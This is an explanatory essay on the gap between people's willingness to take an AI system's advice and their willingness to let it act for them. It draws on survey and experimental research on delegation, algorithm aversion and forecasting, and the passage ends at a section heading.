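# Why users accept AI advice but withhold authority to act

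## What it means to take advice and to hand over authority

Advice from an AI system is output that a person may use or ignore before deciding and acting. Authority to act is permission for the system to carry out a decision without a person approving it first. Such authority has become an everyday matter with AI agents, which are systems with tools that let them send messages, run code or pay for things. Many people readily ask an agent what to do but hesitate to let it act for them. The gap is the difference between how often people take an AI system's advice and how often they let it act, for the same task where possible. If the gap is wide and lasts, capable agents will spend much of their time waiting for approval, but if it closes after a few weeks of use, it will hardly slow them.

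### One booking, done four ways

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's evening flight and the traveller turns to an AI assistant. The assistant could only list the remaining flights, with fares and arrival times. It could also recommend the 7:10 the next morning. It could choose the 7:10, fill in the passenger details and show a button marked "confirm". Or it could book the seat and send the boarding pass.

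| The assistant | Gathering the flights | Comparing them | Choosing one | Making the booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| informs | Assistant | Assistant | Traveller | Traveller |
| recommends | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant proposes, traveller decides | Traveller |
| prepares the booking | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant proposes, traveller decides | Assistant, once the traveller approves |
| books | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |

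The columns follow the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate some stages more than others. The assistant that only informs is highly automated in the first two stages and not at all in the last two.

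The table changes very little between preparing the booking and making it, because the assistant does nearly the same work in both cases. When the assistant makes the booking, the traveller saves one tap but gives up a veto, the right to inspect a proposed action and stop it. People may value that right for more than the errors it catches. The gap is therefore mostly about permission, since a person can hand over almost all of the labour and still keep the authority.

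*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, separating execution (how much of the task the AI performs) from collaboration, leadership and authority. The study surveyed 289 American adults with some experience of AI about 45 everyday tasks. One respondent would delegate nearly all of the execution but keep the authority, wanting an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

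This distinction makes delegation hard to measure with a single question. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of each task respondents would want a fully capable AI to do, and 15% of the answers were "the entire amount". Someone who gives that answer may still expect a confirm button. When respondents described in their own words how the AI should work, only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. The question did not mention approval, so we can't safely conclude that the other respondents would give up that right.

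Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. A traveller who used to search now checks instead, which is a different task and easy to do badly. Wheeler and colleagues begin with an invented user, Maya, who approves four of her agent's actions with a tap, including a cheaper flight to her sister's wedding. She hesitates when the same agent offers to adjust her blood-pressure medication. Maya has formal authority over the flight, but an observer can learn little from a quick tap about how much of that authority she exercised.

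### Measuring how far people take advice

Psychologists usually study advice with the judge-advisor system, a procedure in which a person makes an estimate, receives someone else's estimate and then gives a final answer. The standard score is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used weight on advice in an experiment where 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound short of the truth. If a participant first guessed 143 pounds and then moved to 152, they would have covered 9 of the 20 pounds between their guess and the advice, so their weight on advice would be 9/20, or 0.45. Staying at 143 would give 0, and copying the advice would give 1.

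The average was 0.45 among participants who believed that an algorithm had produced the figure and 0.30 among those who believed that other people had. Researchers call this pattern algorithm appreciation. Its counterpart, algorithm aversion, is choosing human judgment over an algorithm's when the algorithm performs at least as well.

The comparison between labels matters because people discount advice from nearly everyone. Yaniv (2004) found in *Receiving Other People's Advice* that respondents tended to give their own opinion more weight than the advisor's. A low score for an AI advisor may therefore reflect people's preference for their own opinions and have little to do with the advisor being an AI.

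An average can also hide what individuals did. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) puts the usual mean at 0.2 to 0.3 and proposes a model in which a person first declines the advice, adopts it outright or settles somewhere between. A mean of 0.25 could result from everyone moving a quarter of the way toward the advice, or from three people in four ignoring it and the fourth copying it. A person who copies the advice comes close to letting the advisor decide, but sees the answer before adopting it.

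### Measuring delegation

To measure delegation, experimenters have people choose who decides and tie payment to the result. Logg and colleagues did this in another experiment with 403 participants. The task was to estimate where one US state ranked, from 1 to 50, by the number of airline passengers who departed from it in 2011. A correct answer earned a dollar, and a close one earned less, down to ten cents. Participants chose whose estimate would set their bonus before they made any estimate or saw the information to base one on.

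When one group chose between using the algorithm's estimate and their own, 66% chose the algorithm's, compared with 88% in a second group that chose between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's. Only the first choice tests whether people will give up a decision of their own. The second group had to rely on someone else's estimate either way, so their choices show which delegate they preferred.

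Logg and colleagues had to drop weight on advice for this experiment because the formula makes no sense for advice to oneself. They also argue that the two measures capture somewhat different things, because people can endorse an advisor and still fail to act on the advice. Someone taking advice sees the figure before deciding what to do with it, whereas these participants committed themselves to a figure they had not seen, just as users do with a booking when they let an agent book a flight unsupervised.

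It is tempting to measure the gap by subtracting one score from the other. The arithmetic fails even when the task and the algorithm are identical. Suppose a person's own guesses typically miss by 12 pounds and an algorithm's by 10 (the square root of the average squared error), the errors are independent, and neither source leans high or low. The most accurate final estimate weights each source by the inverse of its squared error. The best weight on advice is then

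12² / (12² + 10²) = 144 / 244 = 0.59

and the blended estimate typically misses by about 7.7 pounds, which beats either source alone. Now make the same person pick one source outright. The algorithm is slightly better, so a person who wants the bonus should pick it every time. A single, unchanging opinion of the algorithm yields 0.59 on one measure and 100% on the other. Swap the two error sizes and the scores become 0.41 and 0%. In neither case does the difference contain any wish to keep or to shed control; it arises because one measure allows compromise and the other forbids it.

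Reviews of the field have this problem too. *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2020) covers 84 experiments and counts three responses as aversion: choosing a human over an algorithm, using a human's support more often, and rating a human's actions more favourably. A person could easily show one of these behaviours or attitudes without the others.

### What a fair comparison needs

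A comparison that isolates authority has to keep the task, system and people the same, change only the role, and measure both roles on one scale. The closest model is an experiment by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026). *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* states that "choosing an advisor to consult is distinct from authorizing it to act".

The 121 participants first got to know three AI advisors by reading their replies to eight everyday dilemmas. Participants then considered six new tasks, such as handling an apology, dividing a charity donation or screening job candidates. For each task, they chose which advisor they would consult and which they would allow to act on their behalf, and they could answer "None of them" to either question. The refusal rates for the two roles can be compared directly because the same people judged the same systems on the same six tasks, without seeing in advance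 what an advisor would say or do in either role.

Park and colleagues also included a drafting role, in which an advisor wrote a message for the participant to review. Comparisons with that role are weaker because it used different situations, in which friends had sent messages asking for advice. Also, in any study that asks the same person both questions about one task, the person can see what the experimenter is varying and may draw a sharper line between consulting and acting than they would in ordinary life.

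Using separate groups avoids this, but it means comparing different people. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had participants play firms that compete on price, in five games of many rounds each. At the start of a game, 100 participants could let an algorithm set all their prices until the game ended. Another 100 could choose to get the same algorithm's prices as recommendations, which appeared already filled in on the screen but could be overwritten in any round. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% across the games and the two groups, and it was significantly higher in the group that could override the algorithm.

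Even though payment made the choice real, a refusal in that experiment is hard to interpret. The algorithm had learned to hold the price at 4 as long as the rival did the same, which earned each firm 120 a round. A participant who expected a rival's algorithm to charge 4 could set a price of 3 by hand, take all 60 customers and earn 180 in that round, before the algorithm retaliated. Some participants may have kept control because they disliked giving it up, and others because they saw the chance to earn 180.

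### Attitudes, answers and actions

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, while reliance is a behaviour. They often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A traveller with ten minutes to make a connection may let the assistant book despite doubting it. Another traveller may think the assistant is excellent but still book by hand because the charge goes on their employer's card.

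The airline-passenger experiment gives a hint of how far confidence in an algorithm can differ from the choice to rely on it. Participants who chose between the algorithm's estimates and their own rated their confidence in the algorithm's at 3.72 on average and in their own at 2.86, yet a third of them kept their own. This doesn't prove that people acted against their own judgment, because those who kept their own estimates may have been a minority who thought theirs were better. But it does show that the average attitude doesn't predict what everyone will do.

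Surveys raise a further problem, because both variables in a finding may be self-reported. Wheeler and colleagues found that each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half a point more desired automation, after adjustment for other factors. This links an attitude to a stated preference, since nobody in the survey handed anything to a working agent. Wheeler and colleagues caution that preferences may change once people experience real errors, benefits and inconvenience.

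Real consequences could make people either more or less willing to hand over authority. A participant who says in a questionnaire that they would not let an advisor answer an apology does not then have to write the answer, and one who says they would does not risk sending a friend a clumsy message. The choices in the experiment by Park and colleagues were hypothetical in this way. Researchers observed actual choices in the pricing experiment and in the airline-passenger task, where the choices set a bonus of at most a dollar. It is much harder to observe real decisions about medication or job candidates than to ask about hypothetical ones or to watch people make choices with little money at stake. Records of how people use working products help, although the task, the system and the user usually all vary together in them.

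### Candidate reasons for withholding authority

A traveller may accept an assistant's flight recommendation but refuse to let it book the flight. Some of the possible reasons below come from the list that Wheeler and colleagues gave respondents who wanted little or no automation.

- The assistant might make a mistake, and the traveller would bear the consequences.
- The traveller may have seen the assistant err before and lost confidence in it.
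- Some actions are hard to undo, such as buying a ticket without a refund.
- Having the final say may be worth something to the traveller whatever the outcome.
- The assistant may miss what is particular to this traveller's case, or lack the human understanding that the matter calls for.
- Acting requires access to accounts, money and personal data that advice can often do without.
- The company behind the assistant may have commercial interests that differ from the traveller's.
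- Somebody has to answer for the result, and an employer, an insurer or the law may insist that it be a person.
- The traveller may enjoy the task or regard it as theirs to do.
- Pressing "confirm" takes a second, so handing over that last step may save too little to bother.
- The traveller may simply not have used the assistant for long enough to know when it can manage alone.

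## The same assistant asked to advise, to draft and to act

In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants turned down all three AI advisors in 12% of their choices about whom to consult and in 38% of their choices about whom to let act. Both sets of choices concerned the same six tasks. The difference was 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.8 to 32.2.

### How the advisors differed

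Park and colleagues built the three advisors separately for each participant. They recruited participants online in the US and the UK, who first filled in a questionnaire that describes 21 people with different priorities and asks how similar each one is to the respondent. The answers show how highly someone ranks values such as achievement, security or care for friends. Each of the eight dilemmas set two such values against each other, and the researchers treated the option that matched the participant's higher-scoring value as the one their values favoured.

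In one dilemma, a best friend's thirtieth birthday party clashes with preparation for a big presentation on Monday. For a participant who put care for friends above achievement, the first advisor recommended going to the party because the friend needed support. The second also recommended going, but because keeping demanding commitments builds a reputation. The third argued from friendship but recommended staying at home, because an exhausted guest is poor company. The first advisor matched the participant on both decision and reasons, the second on the decision alone, and the third on the reasons alone. Each kept to its pattern in all eight dilemmas.

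Three of the new tasks were personal: a disagreement with someone close, a hostile comment on a public post and an apology to a friend. The remaining three affected other people: splitting $1,000 among charities, choosing which job candidates advance and removing posts from a forum. Acting meant completing the whole task, so for the apology, participants said which advisor, if any, they would allow to write and send it.

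In the drafting role, participants could answer each of five friends from scratch or start from an advisor's draft, and they declined the draft in 27% of choices.

| Role | What the participant still controls | Refused every advisor | Personal tasks | Tasks affecting others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | The decision and the action | 12% | 11% | 13% |
| Draft | Editing and sending | 27% | – | – |
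| Act | Nothing after giving permission | 38% | 37% | 40% |

The gap was almost the same for a participant's own relationships as for other people's job applications. This is a little surprising, because Park and colleagues varied the tasks in this respect on the basis of earlier research. The comparison is rough, though, because there were only three tasks of each kind.

### Who refused

More than half of the refusals behind the 38% rate came from people who refused on every task, according to the counts that Park and colleagues give. When the question was whom to let act, 93 of the 121 participants chose an advisor at least once and 28 never did. Those 28 people made 168 of the 726 choices about acting, which accounts for about 23 of the 38 percentage points. The remaining refusals came from participants who let an advisor act on some tasks but not others.

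Only 7 participants never chose an advisor to consult, and they account for about 6 of the 12 points there. Blanket refusal therefore makes up roughly 17 points of the 26-point gap. The other 9 come from people who would let an AI act on some tasks but not others.

The same 7 people also never chose an advisor for drafting or acting. That leaves 21 participants, about one in six, who would consult an AI on at least one task but let it act on none. The 93 who let it act at least once did so in about 80% of their choices. Six hypothetical tasks are too few to show that anyone refuses on principle, but the gap in this experiment seems to come more from a minority who firmly refuse than from a mild reluctance that everyone shares.

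The minority are harder to identify. Participants whose questionnaire answers put one value well above its rival were more likely to refuse help with drafting. The top third of the sample on this measure refused it in 41% of choices, compared with 16% for the bottom third. They also refused to consult the assistant more often, in 17% of choices compared with 5%. Refusals to let the assistant act ranged from 33% to 45% across all three groups, with no statistically significant trend.

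### Shared values did not earn permission

People might withhold authority because they expect an AI to choose differently than they would. If so, they should have been most willing to let the advisor that shared both their decisions and their reasons act for them.

A record of agreement across eight dilemmas brought no visible advantage. Among participants who let some advisor act, choices split almost evenly, at 34%, 33% and 33% on the personal tasks and 32%, 34% and 34% on the others.

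This is fairly weak evidence against the explanation. The confidence intervals allow for a difference of about 12 points in either direction. Park and colleagues also inferred each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking what the participant would do. When separate annotators compared pairs of replies that recommended the same thing for different reasons, they rated the difference at only 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, so some participants may not have noticed which advisor was on their side.

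The pattern was different when participants could see the replies and chose whom they would ask. The most popular advisor, with 40% of choices, used the participant's own values to argue for the opposite decision. The fully matching advisor got 31%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice partly in order to consider alternatives. An advisor that argues the other side is useful to someone who will still make the decision, but an agent with the same habit would do things its user might not have chosen. The preference weakened in the new tasks, where the balance between these two advisors shifted 12.9 points toward the fully matching one.

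### How far to trust the 26 points

Three features of the study probably widened the gap between participants' willingness to consult an advisor and their willingness to let it act. Participants chose without seeing what the advisor would do, which matters more for acting, because a person who consults an advisor sees the answer before doing anything about it. Permission was also all or nothing, so participants could not set a spending limit, ask for a delay before sending or reserve a way to undo the action. The two questions about each task also appeared one above the other on the same screen, which invited participants to contrast them. The choices were hypothetical too, which could have either widened or narrowed the gap.

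The experiment had no human delegate, which seems to me the more serious omission for anyone who wants to learn about AI in particular.

Many people would not let a friend or secretary send an apology for them either, so some of the 26 points may reflect a reluctance to delegate to anyone.

Participants could veto any draft, yet they refused drafting 15 points more often than consultation. If losing that veto were the only obstacle, drafting should have been about as acceptable as consultation. But the friends' messages differed from the six tasks, and someone whose friend has asked for advice may feel that they owe the friend their own words. The 26 points therefore can't be divided neatly into a part due to writing and a part due to authority.

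Participants let an advisor act in 62% of their choices, including 60% of those that affected other people. They did so even though they knew each advisor only from eight short replies, had never seen it carry anything out and could not inspect the action first.

### Options from an AI, recommendations from a person

Some people would rather an AI not even make a recommendation. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov asked laypeople how they would like an advisor to behave in a health scenario and a financial one. The designs included "complete agency", in which the advisor supplies only information, and "guided agency", in which it adds a recommendation. Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred to get only information from an AI, but wanted a recommendation as well from a human expert.

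For the traveller with the cancelled flight, this would mean wanting a list of departures from the assistant and a suggestion from a travel agent. The consulting role in the experiment by Park and colleagues can't show whether participants had this preference, because every advisor made a recommendation. Someone who agreed to consult an advisor may have wanted its arguments and cared little about its recommendation.

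The finding seems to conflict with the weight-guessing experiment, in which people relied more on the same estimate when they believed it came from an algorithm. The tasks may explain the difference, since a man's weight has a correct answer, while a choice about treatment or savings depends partly on what the person wants. People could also ask only for information and still follow a recommendation if they get one.

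In a passage quoted in the blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, Wiesenfeld and Nov observe that many people keep using agentic systems that decide for them, despite the overwhelming preference in their study for designs that preserve the user's agency. They ask whether designers should follow what people say they want or what they choose in practice.

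### How much of a task people would hand over

In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, each of the 289 respondents rated one randomly chosen task from each of nine areas of life, which produced 2,601 ratings. Respondents were asked how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, and most answers fell between none and all. They answered "none" in 16.0% of cases, "a little" in 17.7%, "a moderate amount" in 25.6%, "a lot" in 25.8% and "the entire amount" in 15.0%.

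The averages below run from 0 for "none" to 4 for "the entire amount".

| Area | Average | Two of the five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels; making a packing list |
| Communication | 2.37 | Scheduling appointments; translating |
| Learning | 2.26 | Making flashcards; summarising academic papers |
| Household | 2.09 | Adjusting heating and lighting; finding recipes |
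| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling unused subscriptions; budgeting |
| Workplace | 1.96 | Evaluating job applicants; preparing expense claims |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Tracking medication; looking into symptoms |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories or articles; editing video |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Journaling; finding ways to cope with stress |

Mental health differs clearly from the other areas, with "none" in 31.8% of answers. The other eight are within half a point of each other. Personal finance divided people more than its middling average suggests. "None" made up 18.7% of answers and "the entire amount" made up 17.0%, both among the three highest shares for any area.

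The ranking reflects labour more than authority. Travel comes first, but an AI that writes a whole packing list has received no authority, whereas one that does half the work of booking a flight may have spent several hundred dollars. Wheeler and colleagues chose the tasks to cover common activities and did not systematically vary stakes or reversibility. The tasks averaged fewer than 60 ratings each, too few for firm comparisons between them.

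Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people would hand over to it, even though respondents were told to suppose that it could do the task completely. Either they did not fully accept that supposition, or their trust also depended on things other than competence, such as whose interests the AI would serve.

Several other answers went with a wish for more automation once Wheeler and colleagues had adjusted for the rest:

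- Each extra point of wanting the AI to take the lead in a team, on a five-point scale, went with 0.20 points more automation.
- Having already used AI for the same task went with 0.16 points more.
- Each extra point of expected financial savings went with 0.07 points more.
- Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with 0.08 points less.

None of these associations establishes a cause. People who have tried AI for a task may want more automation because it worked, or they may have tried it because they already wanted automation. Wanting the AI to lead is also so similar to wanting automation that the first does little to explain the second.

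Privacy concern, which was highest in mental health and personal finance, had no association of its own with refusal. But people who worry about their data may trust the AI less for that reason, and a model that holds trust constant would then hide much of the effect. The survey therefore doesn't show that privacy is unimportant to people who refuse. How much a task affected the well-being of people the respondent cared about also had no association with refusal after adjustment. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that refusal rates were similar for personal tasks and tasks affecting others.

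### Do people want bounded autonomy?

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does substantial parts of a task while humans keep oversight or the final decision. Respondents' trust ratings give this some support. On a five-point scale, they averaged 3.43 for a team of a human and an AI, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.02 for an AI agent alone. Earlier research that Wheeler and colleagues cite found that workers most often want an equal partnership with AI agents in their job tasks.

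The open answers support the conclusion less well. Of 2,156 usable answers about how the AI should do the task, 48.0% (roughly 1,030) asked it to perform the task, take an action or produce the finished result, while 8.8% (roughly 190) explicitly kept the final say for the user. The respondent who wanted to approve every appointment is a clear example of bounded autonomy, but answers of that kind were uncommon.

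The largest category of answers doesn't establish the conclusion, because people can ask for help without asking for a veto. In that category, which made up 66.2% of answers, respondents asked the AI to help, suggest, explain or work alongside them, and 25.6% of answers combined such a request with one for autonomous execution. Someone who writes "help me check things and remind me" has described a service without saying who decides.

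Neither percentage measures authority well. The 48.0% overstates the demand for unsupervised action because it includes answers that asked for a translation or a draft, which a person can still read before using. The 8.8% probably understates the wish for control. Wheeler and colleagues put the question only to respondents who wanted at least some automation, which leaves out the firmest refusals, and a single researcher coded the answers. The respondents were also friendlier to AI than most people, with 61.9% having a positive attitude to it and over half using a language model at least daily.

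In these answers, the form of help people wanted depended heavily on the task. Requests for autonomous execution appeared in 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments, while 91.9% of answers about support with emotional distress included requests for assistance or collaboration.

### What users did when they could choose

Questionnaires can't show whether people do what they say. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) recorded what 73 undergraduates did on a website for managing posts, user accounts and permissions. One group of 25 could use the ordinary pages or ask a built-in AI assistant to do things for them. Another 25 had the same choice but were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The other 23 had no assistant.

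Everyone worked through the same 16 tasks in the same order. Some tasks only required reading, such as finding how many users had a given nationality. Others involved creating, updating or deleting something. The assistant could make these changes itself, and the website then jumped to the affected page so the user could see the result.

Dizon and colleagues expected people to use the assistant less as the operations became more dangerous. They counted messages to the assistant during each task and found averages of 0.39 for reading, 0.39 for deleting, 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for updating. The differences were not statistically significant. People sent about as many messages when deleting, where they had the most to lose, as when reading, the operation closest to asking for information.

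That result can't simply replace the 26 points. A count of messages doesn't show whether a student told the assistant to delete a post or asked where the post was and then deleted it by hand. People may also handle risk by giving more careful instructions, which can take more messages. And the records belonged to an experimental website, so a wrong deletion would have done the students little harm. Dizon and colleagues treat the finding on risk as inconclusive.

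Their more informative finding is that differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in use of the assistant. Some students used it for many tasks and others hardly used it, much as a minority of participants in the hypothetical experiment refused every request to act. Dizon and colleagues suspect that a stable tendency to trust machines explains these differences, but they did not measure trust, so habit or a preference for doing things by hand could explain them equally well.

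The assistant may also have offered too little benefit to persuade the students who ignored it. Students told to rely on it averaged 5.7 clicks per task, against 10.0 for students without it, but the groups did not differ significantly in speed. A student who already knew which button to press had little to gain from describing the task to an assistant. Even students told to use it as much as possible used it only modestly more, on average, than those who were free to choose.

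## Forecasting experiments with imperfect algorithms

In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the people who refused to let an AI advisor act had not seen it fail. Forecasting experiments can show how seeing an algorithm fail affects people's willingness to hand over a decision, because researchers can measure each forecast's error and pay people for accuracy. The algorithms are statistical models that only produce numbers, but people still hand over authority when they choose to have the model's forecast count instead of a person's.

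### What people do after seeing errors

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people act as business school admissions officers. Participants saw information about real former students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and estimated each student's success as a percentile among classmates. The measure of success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years after graduation. A statistical model forecast each student's success from the same information.

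In the first stage, one group made 15 forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another group saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true answers, a third both made its own forecasts and saw the model's, and a control group skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, and nobody could switch partway through. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

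The model's forecasts were poor but better than the participants'. In the paid stage, the model missed by 22 percentiles on average and participants missed by 27. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. Yet those who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to rely on their own forecasts.

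Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. They found it again in two online experiments where participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, a task that Logg and colleagues later borrowed. The model's errors in those two experiments were about half as large as people's. Across all the experiments, 83% of the participants who could compare the two forecasters had seen the model do better.

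The published test statistics allow a rough comparison of how much seeing the model perform affected participants' choices. Dividing chi-square by the number of people and taking the square root gives a coefficient that ranges from 0, if seeing the model made no difference, to 1, if it determined every choice. The table compares participants who saw both forecasters with participants who had not seen the model perform.

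| Task | Alternative to the model | Chi-square | People | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Own forecasts | 39.94 | 271 | 0.38 |
| Business students | Another participant's forecasts | 13.84 | 264 | 0.23 |
| Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 4.72 | 309 | 0.12 |
| Airline passengers, larger repeat | Own forecasts | 16.83 | 783 | 0.15 |

The effect was much weaker where the model outperformed people by a wide margin, so people did take some account of how good it was. In the smaller airline experiment, the effect was not statistically significant among participants who had seen the model outperform them. The tasks also differed in other ways, as the airline participants were online workers choosing a method for one forecast rather than ten.

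### Were people wrong to lose confidence?

Some of the lost confidence was a sensible correction. In the larger airline experiment, participants with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Participants who had watched the model expected 15, which was still far too many.

People also became more realistic about their own performance. Those with no experience expected to get 17 states exactly right, and those who had tried the task expected 8, but the true figure was about 2. Expectations of the model and of themselves both fell by about half, but participants who had seen both perform still expected the model to be right nearly twice as often as themselves.

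Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from a human's. Their clearest evidence is participants' confidence ratings. In the business-school task, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had only made forecasts, which was not a statistically significant difference. The numbers of perfect forecasts that participants expected don't show the same larger drop for the model, so I would not give that pattern much weight.

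The choices of participants who were equally confident in the model and the human seem more revealing. Most of them bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. When only one forecaster can decide, even a small preference for the human means the model has no influence on the decision.

Participants also thought they were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this may expect to learn from their own bad forecasts but think the model will keep making the same errors. Participants were right that the model would not improve during the experiment, but practice did not make them more accurate than the model.

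### A right to adjust by two points

People who reject an algorithm because it will sometimes be wrong might accept it if they can correct it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested this by asking participants to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. Participants learned in advance that the algorithm's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the algorithm's for 20 students, and their bonus depended on accuracy.

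The first experiment had 288 laboratory participants, who could earn a bonus of up to $5. The second had 816 online participants, who could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents.

| Experiment | What participants could change if they chose the model | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Nothing | 32% |
| Laboratory | Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| Laboratory | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
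| Online | Nothing | 47% |
| Online | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

With a limit of 2 percentiles, a participant could change a forecast of 60 to anything from 58 to 62. Such small adjustments could correct little of the model's typical error of 17.5 percentiles, but allowing them raised acceptance by 21 points. Participants with this limit moved the forecasts by an average of only 1.33 percentiles.

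These participants had no veto. Those who could adjust the model's forecast by at most 2 percentiles had to leave it almost unchanged, even if it looked foolish. In the cancelled-flight example, this would be like an assistant that picks and books the flight but lets the traveller choose the seat. In the laboratory, people were no more likely to choose the model when they could completely overrule half of its forecasts than when they could slightly adjust all of them.

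Dietvorst and colleagues interpret this as a desire for some control, but not a lot. Another reading is that adjusting the model gave participants a part in the work. People who chose an unchangeable model still had to enter their own forecasts, which didn't affect their pay, whereas people who could adjust the model contributed to every forecast that did. The experiments don't show whether participants wanted control or wanted to take part.

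Being able to adjust forecasts also makes people more willing to use a human forecaster. In a supplementary study, the right to adjust by 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's forecasts by a similar amount, from 21% to 41%. The firms in Normann and colleagues' study, which adopted a pricing algorithm more often when they could override it, might have responded to a human pricing manager in the same way.

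Having a little control over the model also affected what people chose later. In a third experiment, with 818 participants, some had to use the model unchanged for ten forecasts and others could adjust it. Everyone then saw how far off those forecasts were and chose a method for ten more. Among those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to do so before. The comparison is slightly biased towards adjustment, because participants with the unchangeable model had made no forecasts themselves and so had not seen how poorly they would do.

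In the second round, people who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as people who used the model alone (18.2). The average error was 20.3 for people who could change the forecasts freely and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. People chose their own method, so some of the difference may reflect who chose each one.

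### Appreciation of advice, within limits

Logg and colleagues found that people favored algorithmic advice in other tasks besides the weight-guessing one described earlier. When participants predicted where songs would place in the Billboard chart, they gave the same advice a weight of 0.37 if it supposedly came from an algorithm and 0.21 if it supposedly came from other people. Participants even gave more weight to an algorithm's advice when predicting how much one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 versus 0.26). Logg and colleagues had asked 119 researchers to predict this result, and on average they expected aversion to the algorithm.

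People can prefer an algorithm to another advisor and still use it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314. Logg and colleagues estimate that an accurate judge should have moved about halfway toward the single person's advice and all the way to the algorithm's. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell further short of the ideal weight for it.

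Experience of forecasting made people less receptive to advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same questions about business and world events to 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. As a result, they forecast less accurately than the public when the advice came from an algorithm, although the two groups did about equally well with advice from a person. A professional who ignores advice this thoroughly shows no gap between accepting it and handing over authority, because they do very little of either.

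### How much depends on the question

The two bodies of work appear to contradict each other partly because the researchers ask people for different things. In *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl describe aversion as rejecting algorithms' decisions more often than humans' decisions, and appreciation as preferring algorithmic advice to human advice. By those definitions, the same person could show both.

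An earlier review by Jussupow and colleagues listed "algorithm agency" among the factors that influence aversion. The term refers to whether an algorithm performs the task itself or only advises a person, who then decides. The figure of 163 pounds in the weight-guessing experiment was advice. When a model's forecasts determine someone's pay and can't be changed, the model performs the task, even though its output is also a number.

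The maths-score experiment comes closest to comparing the two roles directly. One laboratory group was not asked whether to let the model decide. Its members saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Their final forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average. Participants offered the unchangeable model made their own forecasts without seeing the model's, and these differed from it by 18.7 percentiles. Seeing the advice therefore reduced the difference by about 56%, but only 32% of people would let the same model decide for them.

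This is suggestive, but it isn't a clean measure of the gap. As in the earlier arithmetic with weight guesses, people who think their own forecasts are slightly better can sensibly keep the decision and still follow much of the advice. The effect of a 2-percentile adjustment is harder to explain this way, unless very many participants were almost exactly undecided.

The difference between advising and performing also can't explain everything, because people were often willing to let an algorithm decide before they had seen it fail. This happened in the airline-passenger experiment by Logg and colleagues, who also point out that participants without performance information in the 2015 experiments either preferred the model or were indifferent. Dietvorst and colleagues kept the choice of who decides the same and changed only what people had seen, so seeing the model make errors must account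 for the drop in willingness to delegate.

Users may tolerate an algorithm's errors better when it only advises than when it decides. Logg and colleagues cite an experiment by Dijkstra (1999) in which people continued to agree more with an "expert system" than with a human after seeing the system err. Agreeing with a fallible adviser is less risky than letting it decide, since the person can reject the next piece of advice if it looks wrong. But a proper test would vary both the visible errors and the algorithm's role, and none of the forecasting experiments described here did so.

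### Aversion to algorithms or attachment to one's own forecast

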